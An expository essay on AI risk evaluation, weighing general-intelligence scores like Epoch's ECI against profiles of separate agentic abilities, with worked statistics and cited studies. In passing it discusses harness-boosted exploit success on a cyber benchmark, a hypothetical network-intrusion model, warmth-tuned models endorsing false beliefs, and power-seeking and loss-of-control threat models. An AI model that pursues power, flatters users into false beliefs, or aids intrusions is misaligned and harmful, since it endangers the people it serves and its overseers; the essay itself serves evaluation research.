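# Measuring AI Risk: Separate Agentic Abilities or One General-Intelligence Score

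## What is being compared, and what it means to predict risk

Companies, governments and independent testers measure AI systems partly to judge how much harm they could do. They can combine a system's results on many different tests into a single number, or they can separately score the abilities it needs to act on its own over a long stretch of work. These abilities might include planning horizon, which is how long or deep a chain of dependent steps a system can plan and carry out; domain transfer, which is how much skill gained in one field improves performance in another; and environmental adaptability, which is the ability to perform in, and learn from, surroundings that nobody prepared the system for. Whether the separate scores predict harm better than the single number is an empirical question.

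Testers give two hypothetical models, A and B, a set of long tasks and a set of unfamiliar ones. Model A scores 80 out of 100 on the long tasks and 40 on the unfamiliar ones, while model B scores 40 and 80. Both average 60, but one may pose a greater risk than the other. If the feared harm is a break-in to a computer network that takes forty dependent steps along a well-documented route, A looks more dangerous. B may be more dangerous if the defenders rearrange the network during the attack. It is also possible that the difference hardly matters, and that both models succeed about as often as their average would predict.

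Two models can have the same overall score but differ in a specific ability. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same overall score, 53. A few days earlier, it had published their results on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, where GPT-6 Astra fully solved 33.2% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This gap is in reading ability, and we can't infer from it which model is more dangerous.

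### General scores, competence profiles and hazard-specific tests

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test that compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school mathematics word problems, and a model earns credit when its answer exactly matches the correct one. The report's glossary defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, using tools and acting on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes planning and steps with uncertain outcomes in its definition of an agent. It also distinguishes an AI model, the engine that generates outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components.

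For an agent, the most important of those components is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Changing the harness can change a score dramatically. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a type of memory error that attackers can use. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new harness, where it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but scores still depend on the harness, so anyone comparing two scores has to check whether the harnesses matched.

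A *general score* is one number that sums up a system's ability across many tests. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which places models and benchmarks on a common scale. A *competence profile* is a set of separate scores for abilities such as planning horizon, transfer and adaptability. There is weak evidence that models of equal general ability differ in a regular way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one dominant dimension in benchmark results and a much weaker second one, which was only borderline significant. Along the second dimension, models that did well at agentic tasks tended to do worse at vision and mathematics.

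A *hazard-specific test*, such as CyberSecEval 2 or a simulated attack on a company network, measures the ability to do one kind of harm. Hazard-specific tests and competence profiles both break a general score into parts, but they rest on different claims. A profile rests on the claim that a few broad abilities underlie many kinds of harm, while a hazard-specific test doesn't depend on that claim because its tasks are samples of the harm itself. If a simulated network attack forecasts real hacking ability better than a general score does, that is a reason to run simulated network attacks, but it isn't evidence for measuring planning horizon. In a study that mixed the two methods, the success of the hazard-specific test would be mistaken for evidence in favor of the profile.

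The two also fail in different cases. Barnett and Thiergart observe that evaluators can only test for the threats they have thought of. Hazard-specific tests therefore give no warning of harms that nobody has built a test for. A general score or a profile might still give some warning of those harms, but how much is unknown.

### Three meanings of "predicts risk"

People who claim that a measure predicts risk may mean quite different outcomes. The least ambitious claim is that it predicts performance on other tests and at work. A typical study uses a model's results in mathematics and coding to forecast its score on a set of office tasks. Even so, test results can be a poor guide to actual work. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. In another study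 they cite, language models tuned to sound warm had rates of certain errors, such as endorsing false beliefs, that were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

Dangerous capability is a system's ability to cause serious harm if it or its user tries to. GPT-4 Turbo's 71% on buffer overflows is a partial measure of it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such results establish only a lower bound on a system's ability, because a failure may just mean that the testers used a poor harness.

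Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. An example is the chance that somebody uses a given model to shut down a hospital's computers within the next year, weighted by how badly the shutdown would harm patients. Risk depends partly on a system's capability, but also on factors such as its propensity to attempt harm, who has access to it, and the safeguards around it. Following a distinction that Shevlane and colleagues drew in 2023, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that showing a system can complete a task reveals little by itself about when the system will attempt it.

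Evidence that a measure predicts one of these outcomes does not show that it predicts another. A profile of separate abilities could predict performance on office work very well but add nothing to predictions of hacking ability. It could also predict hacking ability well while the number of actual break-ins depended mostly on who had access to the model.

### The statistics of a fair comparison

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by general score and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a hacking test. Four models are off by one place and one by none, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. The usual formula for rank correlation, with n models and a difference d in each model's two ranks, gives

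ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are exactly reversed. Among the real benchmarks that Epoch AI compared, the median rank correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI warns that a sample spanning many years yields high correlations whatever the tests measure, because a model from 2019 and a model from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test.

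The share of variance explained, written R², measures how much better a prediction is than guessing the average every time. Suppose four models score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on the hacking test. Their average is 55, and guessing 55 for each gives squared errors of 225, 25, 25 and 225, which sum to 500. If a formula that uses the general score predicts 45, 50, 55 and 70, its squared errors sum to 50, so R² is 1 − 50/500, or 0.9. For a straight-line prediction from a single measure, R² equals the square of the ordinary correlation, so even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained.

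R² comes out too high when analysts compute it on the same models they used to build the formula. A formula with a weight for each of eight abilities, plus a constant, has nine adjustable numbers, which analysts can nearly always set to reproduce the scores of nine models exactly, even if the scores are random. *Held-out prediction* avoids this problem by fitting the formula on some results and testing it on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this with twelve benchmarks from a public ranking, four of which stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Zhu predicted each of those four from the other eleven, fitting on four fifths of the models and testing on the remaining fifth, in rotation. The held-out R² was 0.771 using a plain average of the eleven and 0.808 using three statistical factors (summary dimensions computed from the same eleven).

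The difference between those two figures, about 0.04, is the sort of quantity that matters for the whole dispute. *Incremental validity* is what a measure adds to a prediction once a simpler measure is already in use. It is the right standard because a profile always contains at least as much information as its own average. Anyone who knows that model A scored 80 and 40 can work out the 60, and nobody who knows only the 60 can recover the 80 and the 40. On the models used for fitting, then, a flexible enough formula that uses the whole profile can never do worse than one that uses the average, and a victory there is worth nothing. The comparison worth making is

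gain = R²(general score and profile) − R²(general score alone),

with both terms computed on held-out results. This gain can be negative, since every extra weight is one more thing to estimate from limited data, and a badly estimated weight spoils predictions. Zhu's three factors beat the average under linear formulas, which fitted the data best. Under methods that use decision trees they lost to it. It also makes sense to keep the general score in both terms. A score that draws on dozens of benchmarks may hold information that a short profile lacks, and dropping it would turn the comparison into a contest between two different collections of tests.

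### Whether the tests measure what their names claim

If a test labelled "adaptability" improves the forecast, it might do so because it measures adaptability, or because it measures something else, such as skill at following long instructions. The degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure is its *construct validity*, a term from psychology, where researchers face the same difficulty with traits they cannot observe directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. Kearns also shows that when researchers apply the standard methods of psychology to benchmark results, the "capability" they extract is often a proxy for the size of the model.

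*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Keyword searches and automatic screening narrowed 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, the latest from 2024, to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected the 445. Only 53.4% of these offered any evidence of construct validity, and the standard for evidence was not high. A paper could meet it, for instance, by using real-world tasks so that the problems reflected actual coding. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

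In 61.2% of the papers reviewed, the ability under test was a compound of several others. Bean and colleagues give the example of "agentic capabilities", which one benchmark treats as a mixture of recognising a user's intent, alignment and producing structured output. They recommend scoring such components separately. This supports using profiles, but on the grounds that separate scores are easier to interpret, not that they predict harm. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also didn't cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so its percentages may not hold for the tests that AI developers build for themselves.

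Tests with different names may not measure different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests with the same label agreed with one another more than tests with different labels did. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, they often did not. Some safety tests agreed more with tests of something else than with other tests of the same concept. One example is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym and then asks who is strong; the correct reply is that one cannot tell. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests, presumably because a model can miss the correct reply through poor reasoning as easily as through bias. Two benchmarks with the same answer format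 and scoring format also resembled each other more than two benchmarks with the same concept did.

This result weakens the case for a profile of separate abilities but does not rule it out. Desai and colleagues left out multi-turn tasks to save computing costs, but planning and adaptation would show in long, multi-step tasks. They also did not remove the effect of the general ability that raises nearly all scores together. Researchers would need to test planning horizon, transfer and adaptability directly to find out whether they vary separately.

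### Too few models, too many abilities, too few harms

Even with valid tests, there is little data for a fair comparison. Zhu started from 548 entries in the ranking. Of these, 421 had enough scores to be usable, and only 96 had a score on all twelve benchmarks. Some of the 96 were the same model at different settings, so they were not independent, and removing the repeats left 89. That is a small sample for estimating the separate effects of several abilities, though it is larger than is usual for tests that take an agent hours to complete.

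A profile could include any number of abilities. A researcher who tests twenty irrelevant ones at the 5% significance threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears to matter, if the tests are independent. Fixing the hypotheses in advance, as Zhu did, guards against this, but it doesn't help when abilities rise together. The average rank correlation between benchmarks in Zhu's data was 0.79. When two abilities are that closely correlated, researchers can tell which one predicts risk only from the few models that are strong in one and weak in the other. Models A and B from the beginning would be ideal for this, but real models rarely have such uneven abilities.

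Data on outcomes are the scarcest. Testing whether profiles predict risk requires a record of harms with enough cases to compare across models, but Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks. Researchers therefore predict something they can measure, usually another benchmark or a dangerous capability. Zhu concedes that the study lacks any criterion from outside the ranking, so its results are not evidence about professional work in the field, let alone harm. Measurements of dangerous capability can also change with the harness, so a formula that correctly forecast GPT-4 Turbo's 5% on buffer overflows would have seemed accurate only until someone changed the harness.

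## One number for general ability: how it is built and why it fits

Building a general score requires deciding how much each ability counts. These weights can come from a definition of intelligence, a panel of experts, or a statistical model fitted to test results.

### A sum over every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took the theoretical route in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a definition that would apply to a person, an animal or a program, and they settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula,

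Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks each action based on everything it has observed so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and that offer a limited total reward. An environment μ takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter explain in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that the measure is a variant of an ordering from Hutter's theory of AIXI, an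 idealised agent that is provably optimal.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. The more serious objection is to the weights, which Legg and Hutter justify with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal. Even someone who accepts Occam's razor as advice about what to believe might wonder why success in simple environments should count for more. A hospital's computer network, for example, takes many bits to describe, so an agent's ability to break into it would contribute almost nothing to Υ.

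The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Suppose E contained only a maze and a market, and one language needed 3 bits for the maze and 5 for the market. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the market gets a total of 0.119, while one that earns 0.3 and 0.8 gets 0.063. In a language that needs 5 bits for the maze and 3 for the market, the totals become 0.053 and 0.109, so the second agent ranks as more intelligent. Program lengths in any two general-purpose languages can differ only by a limited amount, but that limit can be large, and each bit of difference changes a weight by a factor of two.

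### An average over ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which tests the same people tend to do well on. The list has ten domains, each worth up to 10 points out of a total of 100.

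| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its score of 57 can't be used to judge the best current systems.

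This score also comes with a profile, the column of scores that add up to the total, and the two can support different conclusions about danger. A system with full marks for everything except hearing would score 90, and so would one with full marks for everything except memory storage. The first system's lack of hearing would hardly hinder someone using it to attack a computer network, but a month-long operation might well fail if the second system could not retain what it learned.

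Hendrycks and colleagues give the domains equal weight to reward breadth. The reasoning domain has five parts, including planning and adaptation (defined narrowly as working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback). If the five parts count equally, planning and adaptation together can shift the total by only 4 points. Nobody has shown that equal weights are the right ones for predicting harm, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that they are. They say their measure doesn't directly predict even automation. It is also unclear whether a classification of human abilities suits AI models, whose strengths and weaknesses may group differently.

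### A scale estimated from test results

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates its weights from the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method because benchmarks quickly become too easy, so models released a few years apart are seldom tested on the same ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks, and Google DeepMind, which develops some of the models the index ranks, funded the original paper. Epoch AI holds full rights over the index.

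The method borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. If one model has taken tests P and Q, and another has taken Q and R, their results on Q connect all three tests. Epoch AI compares a model's capability to a chess player's Elo rating, and a benchmark's difficulty to the rating of a chess puzzle. The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

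where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On WeirdML, α(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, so the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.368)), or 59%. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, so the expected score is 72%. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

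A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well near its difficulty and poorly elsewhere. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had an ECI of 174, a record and above the trend that reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra. At 174, the formula and the slopes above imply scores of 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI could no longer distinguish Fable 5.2 from a much better model.

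Epoch AI starts with the scores and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Many solutions fit equally well. Adding 10 to every C and D doesn't change the predictions, because C − D stays the same, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues had used a different convention, under which GPT-5 scored 2.65. Because the scale is a convention, scores of 130 and 150 don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

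Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian version of the method, which returns a range of plausible values for each model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argues that its estimates of uncertainty are better justified. In Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's o1 has an ECI of 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7), and an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The index suggests that Gemini is more capable, but the intervals overlap.

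Ho and colleagues say they assumed a single ability number for simplicity, and acknowledge that it cannot fully describe what a model can do. The assumption still allows a model's scores to be very uneven. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 142.0, got 78% on a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. A single ability can account for this gap if FrontierMath is harder for every model. A better check is whether the formula reproduces the scores across many models. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures probably overstate the fit somewhat, because the formula was fitted to the same scores.

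### How much of the variation is common to all the tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability to explain it. Researchers today often look for such a general factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the largest possible share of the differences between test-takers. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, that share is

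(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.73, the first principal component explains 76% of the variance in standardized scores. If the tests are unrelated, it still explains 10% with ten tests and 25% with four, so percentages from short and long lists of tests aren't directly comparable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share is typically 40–60% in human data.

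The share is at least as large for AI models. Epoch AI analysed benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores each, and found that the first component captured about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight, and the weights were fairly similar, as one would expect of a general factor. But Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores from the models with the most similar results, which may make the data look more orderly than a complete table would.

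Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed ten benchmarks on which Artificial Analysis had published results for 156 models. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading (its correlation with the factor) above 0.76. Ilić and Gignac (2024) covered 591 models and 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, their general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, and they preferred to call it achievement because it looked more like acquired knowledge than like the ability to solve new problems.

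The median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks is also consistent with a single general ability. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared pairs from the same category with pairs from different ones. One median was 0.79 and the other 0.68, but Epoch AI is inconsistent about which was which. Its summary gives the higher figure for pairs from the same category, while its analysis gives it for pairs from different categories. The summary is probably right, because it also describes correlations across categories as "nearly as high" as those within them, which means they are lower. If so, a coding test predicts a model's rank on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test does.

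Epoch AI's warning about samples that span many years applies to all of these results. Krakauer tested how much this matters with 19 models that had complete scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The first component captured 90% of the variance. Krakauer then subtracted the trend in each benchmark's scores over time, so that each model was compared only with what was normal for its release date. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, and the first component still captured 77% of the variance. The passage of time therefore explains some of the general factor, but not all of it. The rest may partly reflect the effect of size that Kearns found, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and training budget.

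Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer interprets this decline as the start of specialisation. But the three samples contain only eight, seven and four models. Four models allow at most three components, so even with random scores the first would capture at least a third of the variance, and usually much more. Krakauer admits that the 64% figure cannot support a statistical conclusion. When Krakauer instead pooled the models, adding them one at a time, the first component on the same four benchmarks never captured less than 90% of the variance.

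Krakauer also looks for specialisation underneath the general factor. After subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark data, 7 of the 10 correlations turn negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer reads this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had masked, but the average is not evidence of that, because if five tests all correlate equally, subtracting what they have in common leaves every pair with a correlation of −1/4. The pairs that depart from that value are more interesting. Two benchmarks of advanced reasoning (MATH and GPQA Diamond) correlate at +0.59 after the subtraction, and a benchmark of school arithmetic correlates at +0.53 with one of short coding problems. But when periods are analysed separately, the first of these correlations drops from +0.92 to +0.13 in about a year, on samples of similar size to those above, so it is hard to say whether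 it reflects a lasting difference between abilities.

### The second component, and two explanations of the first

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", is weak but easy to interpret. Its largest positive weights are on The Agent Company, OSUniverse and OSWorld, in which models do simulated office work or operate a computer, and on an environment based on the factory-building game Factorio. Its largest negative weights are on a test of video understanding, a test of visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest, including GPT-5, are all from OpenAI.

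Ho and colleagues found something similar in their formula's prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Both analyses draw on Epoch AI's collection of scores, so the second adds little independent support. Still, they suggest that a developer's priorities can noticeably affect which tasks a model does well. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and without a similar effort in mathematics its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

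Epoch AI offers two explanations for why the first component is so large. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each take separate work, and developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. There are examples of both in AI. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text, overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

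Strong correlations between tests are weaker evidence for an underlying general ability than they seem. Krakauer discusses an argument that goes back to Godfrey Thomson in 1916. If there are 100 small, independent skills and each test draws on 80 of them at random, any two tests will share about 64 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. Researchers would then find a large general factor even though no general ability exists.

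The difference matters most for models trained in unusual ways. Nearly all the models in these analyses come from developers who want a product that is good at everything. Suppose a military agency instead trains a model on little besides network intrusion. In the deep world, the agency can only make the model a better hacker by making it better in general, so we could see the danger in its general score. In the contingent world, the model could be an excellent hacker with a mediocre general score. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. Conversely, if a developer removed all dangerous biology from a model's training data, a high general score might overstate how much the model could help somebody make a pathogen. We can't estimate the size of either error from a correlation measured on all-purpose models.

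Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. It gives somewhat more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, though this could also be consistent with training that carries over well between tasks. One way to find out would be to give models a test unlike anything they trained on and see whether the general factor predicts their scores.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, giving ten models Raven's matrices, which are three-by-three patterns of shapes to complete. Scores on the image version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. They correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles, although only six models had taken both. This suggests an ability that the general factor misses, but the models may simply have misread the images, since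 their explanations sometimes described features that were not in the picture. And when the researchers combined Raven's matrices with two other tests from human neuropsychology, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the standard benchmarks.

### A scale without a natural unit

The ECI's zero and unit are conventions, like those of the Celsius scale. Differences in Celsius temperature are still meaningful, and Epoch AI similarly says that, in theory, a 10-point rise in the ECI is equally impressive whether it starts from 100 or 140.

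That claim depends on the formula's assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same S-shape, differing only in position and steepness. We could stretch the scale so that every point above 140 counts double, and bend each benchmark's curve to match. The models would stay in the same order and the predicted scores would be exactly the same, but the climb from 140 to 150 would be twice as long as the climb from 130 to 140. The only reason to prefer the original scale is that its curves have a simpler shape, and it isn't obvious why benchmarks of chess puzzles, chemistry questions and programming should all share that shape. The available scores are too few and too noisy to show whether they do.

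The objection most weakens claims about the speed of progress. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The ratio between these rates would be different on a stretched scale. Part of the faster rise may also come from tests that happened to suit reasoning models, since testers introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning at around the time those models arrived.

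Stretching the ECI scale affects risk prediction less. A rank correlation between ECI and hacking ability uses only the order of the models, which stretching doesn't change. A prediction formula that allows for curves can also adjust for the stretching, at least within the range of models used to fit it. Beyond that range, predictions depend partly on an arbitrary choice of spacing. For example, if hacking scores have risen by 2 points for every ECI point so far, whether that rate holds at an ECI of 180 depends partly on how the scale is spaced.

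### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for models

A single difficulty scale also can't fit people and models together, because it implies that every test-taker finds the same tests hard. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions. The formula therefore places their capability above the difficulty of the puzzles and below that of the science questions, which makes the puzzles the easier test. Many models show the reverse, which would make the science questions easier. Changing the slopes can't resolve this contradiction, because the formula always predicts a score of 50% when capability equals difficulty.

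Haznitrama and colleagues found a reversal of this kind within a single test. People averaged 81% on the image version of Raven's matrices in earlier research, but only 43–44% in a small pilot, with nine people per format, where the same sort of puzzle used strings of characters instead of shapes. Models generally did better with the text than with the images.

For comparisons among models, one can reply that people are irrelevant and that a single scale fits the models reasonably well. That reply doesn't help with questions such as whether a model has reached the level of a human expert, which many safety thresholds mention. A more thorough answer is to give each test-taker several abilities. In place of α(C − D), the formula then has

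a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d,

where the θs are the test-taker's four abilities, the a's are the amounts by which a given benchmark draws on each of them, and d sets the benchmark's difficulty. People can now have a high θ for puzzles and a low one for science, while a model has the opposite. The formula still allows one ability to compensate for another, so a model with enough scientific knowledge could in principle make up for being unable to plan. That is a doubtful assumption for a long task in which every step has to succeed.

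A Bayesian version of the ECI with four such abilities, fitted to results for both people and models, separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores better than a single scale does, but the scores alone do not determine what the four abilities are. Most models have been run on only a few of the tests, and repeated runs of the same analysis produce different sets of abilities until the analyst adds assumptions. Examples are that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new version of a model tends to improve on the last. Even then, some runs place the human reference groups differently, most of all on agentic work, where there are very few measurements of human performance.

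## The argument for measuring abilities separately

Any single scale discards some information about a model. The argument for a competence profile is that some of the discarded information concerns danger. It has four premises:

1. Serious harms require particular combinations of abilities.
2. Those abilities vary at least partly independently from one system to another.
3. Testers can measure each of them reliably.
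4. The measurements reveal something about harm that the general score does not.

The first three premises support the fourth but don't guarantee it. Even if a harm requires planning, and planning is distinct and measurable, a general score based on many long tasks might capture nearly all of planning's effect.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose an attack on a network has three parts: finding a flaw, planning a route from the flaw to the valuable data, and adapting when the defenders respond. An uneven model manages these parts with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, while an even model manages each with probability 0.7. Both average 0.7. If the attack needs all three parts, and success at one doesn't change the odds of success at another, the chances are

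uneven model: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243

even model: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343.

The even model is about 40% more likely to succeed, a difference the average doesn't show. The gap would be wider if success at one stage tended to coincide with success at the others, for instance because some networks are easy at every stage. In the extreme case, each model's overall success rate equals the rate for its weakest ability, which is 30% for the uneven model and 70% for the even one.

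But the ranking depends on which abilities a model needs to cause the harm. If a human accomplice does the adapting, the uneven model succeeds 81% of the time and the even model 49%. If any one of the three abilities were enough, the uneven model would again lead, 99.3% to 97.3%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors together in every case, because their importance depends on the route to the harm, and people can do severe damage with systems that have little autonomy. A profile therefore needs an account of how each harm would happen.

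Engineers produce such accounts through probabilistic risk assessment. For a nuclear power plant, analysts trace the sequences of events that could damage the core and estimate the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracing harms in a similar way from an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances (the actions that its tools and surroundings make possible). The paper acknowledges that a modern AI model, unlike a power grid, can't be divided into components with known failure rates, so its estimates come in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Values of 0.243 and 0.343 would usually fall within the same band.

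Experiments could provide stronger evidence for the first premise. Testers could give each agent an expert's plan for a simulated attack and measure how much its success rate rises. If the attack depends on planning, the agents that plan badly should improve the most.

### The combinations that people worry about

The best-known combination comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which concerns systems with three properties at once. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model accurately represents what the system could achieve by gaining power over people. A general score is probably a good indicator of advanced capability, but a system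 could have advanced capability and still be poor at the other two.

Shevlane and colleagues published an early list of dangerous capabilities in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023). It includes abilities to do one kind of harm, such as cyber-offence and acquiring weapons, and abilities that could contribute to many kinds, such as long-horizon planning. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel instead treat generality as one of four dimensions of an agent, alongside autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), and the complexity of its goals. Efficacy depends on access as well as ability, since an agent with access to a bank's payment system can affect more than the same agent without it.

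*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, argues that people could lose control of AI even if it doesn't surpass humans in every field. More limited systems can also be hard to control if companies deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. This is a reason not to wait for a high general score before worrying. But it doesn't straightforwardly support measuring abilities separately, because wide deployment is not an ability and no test of the model would reveal it.

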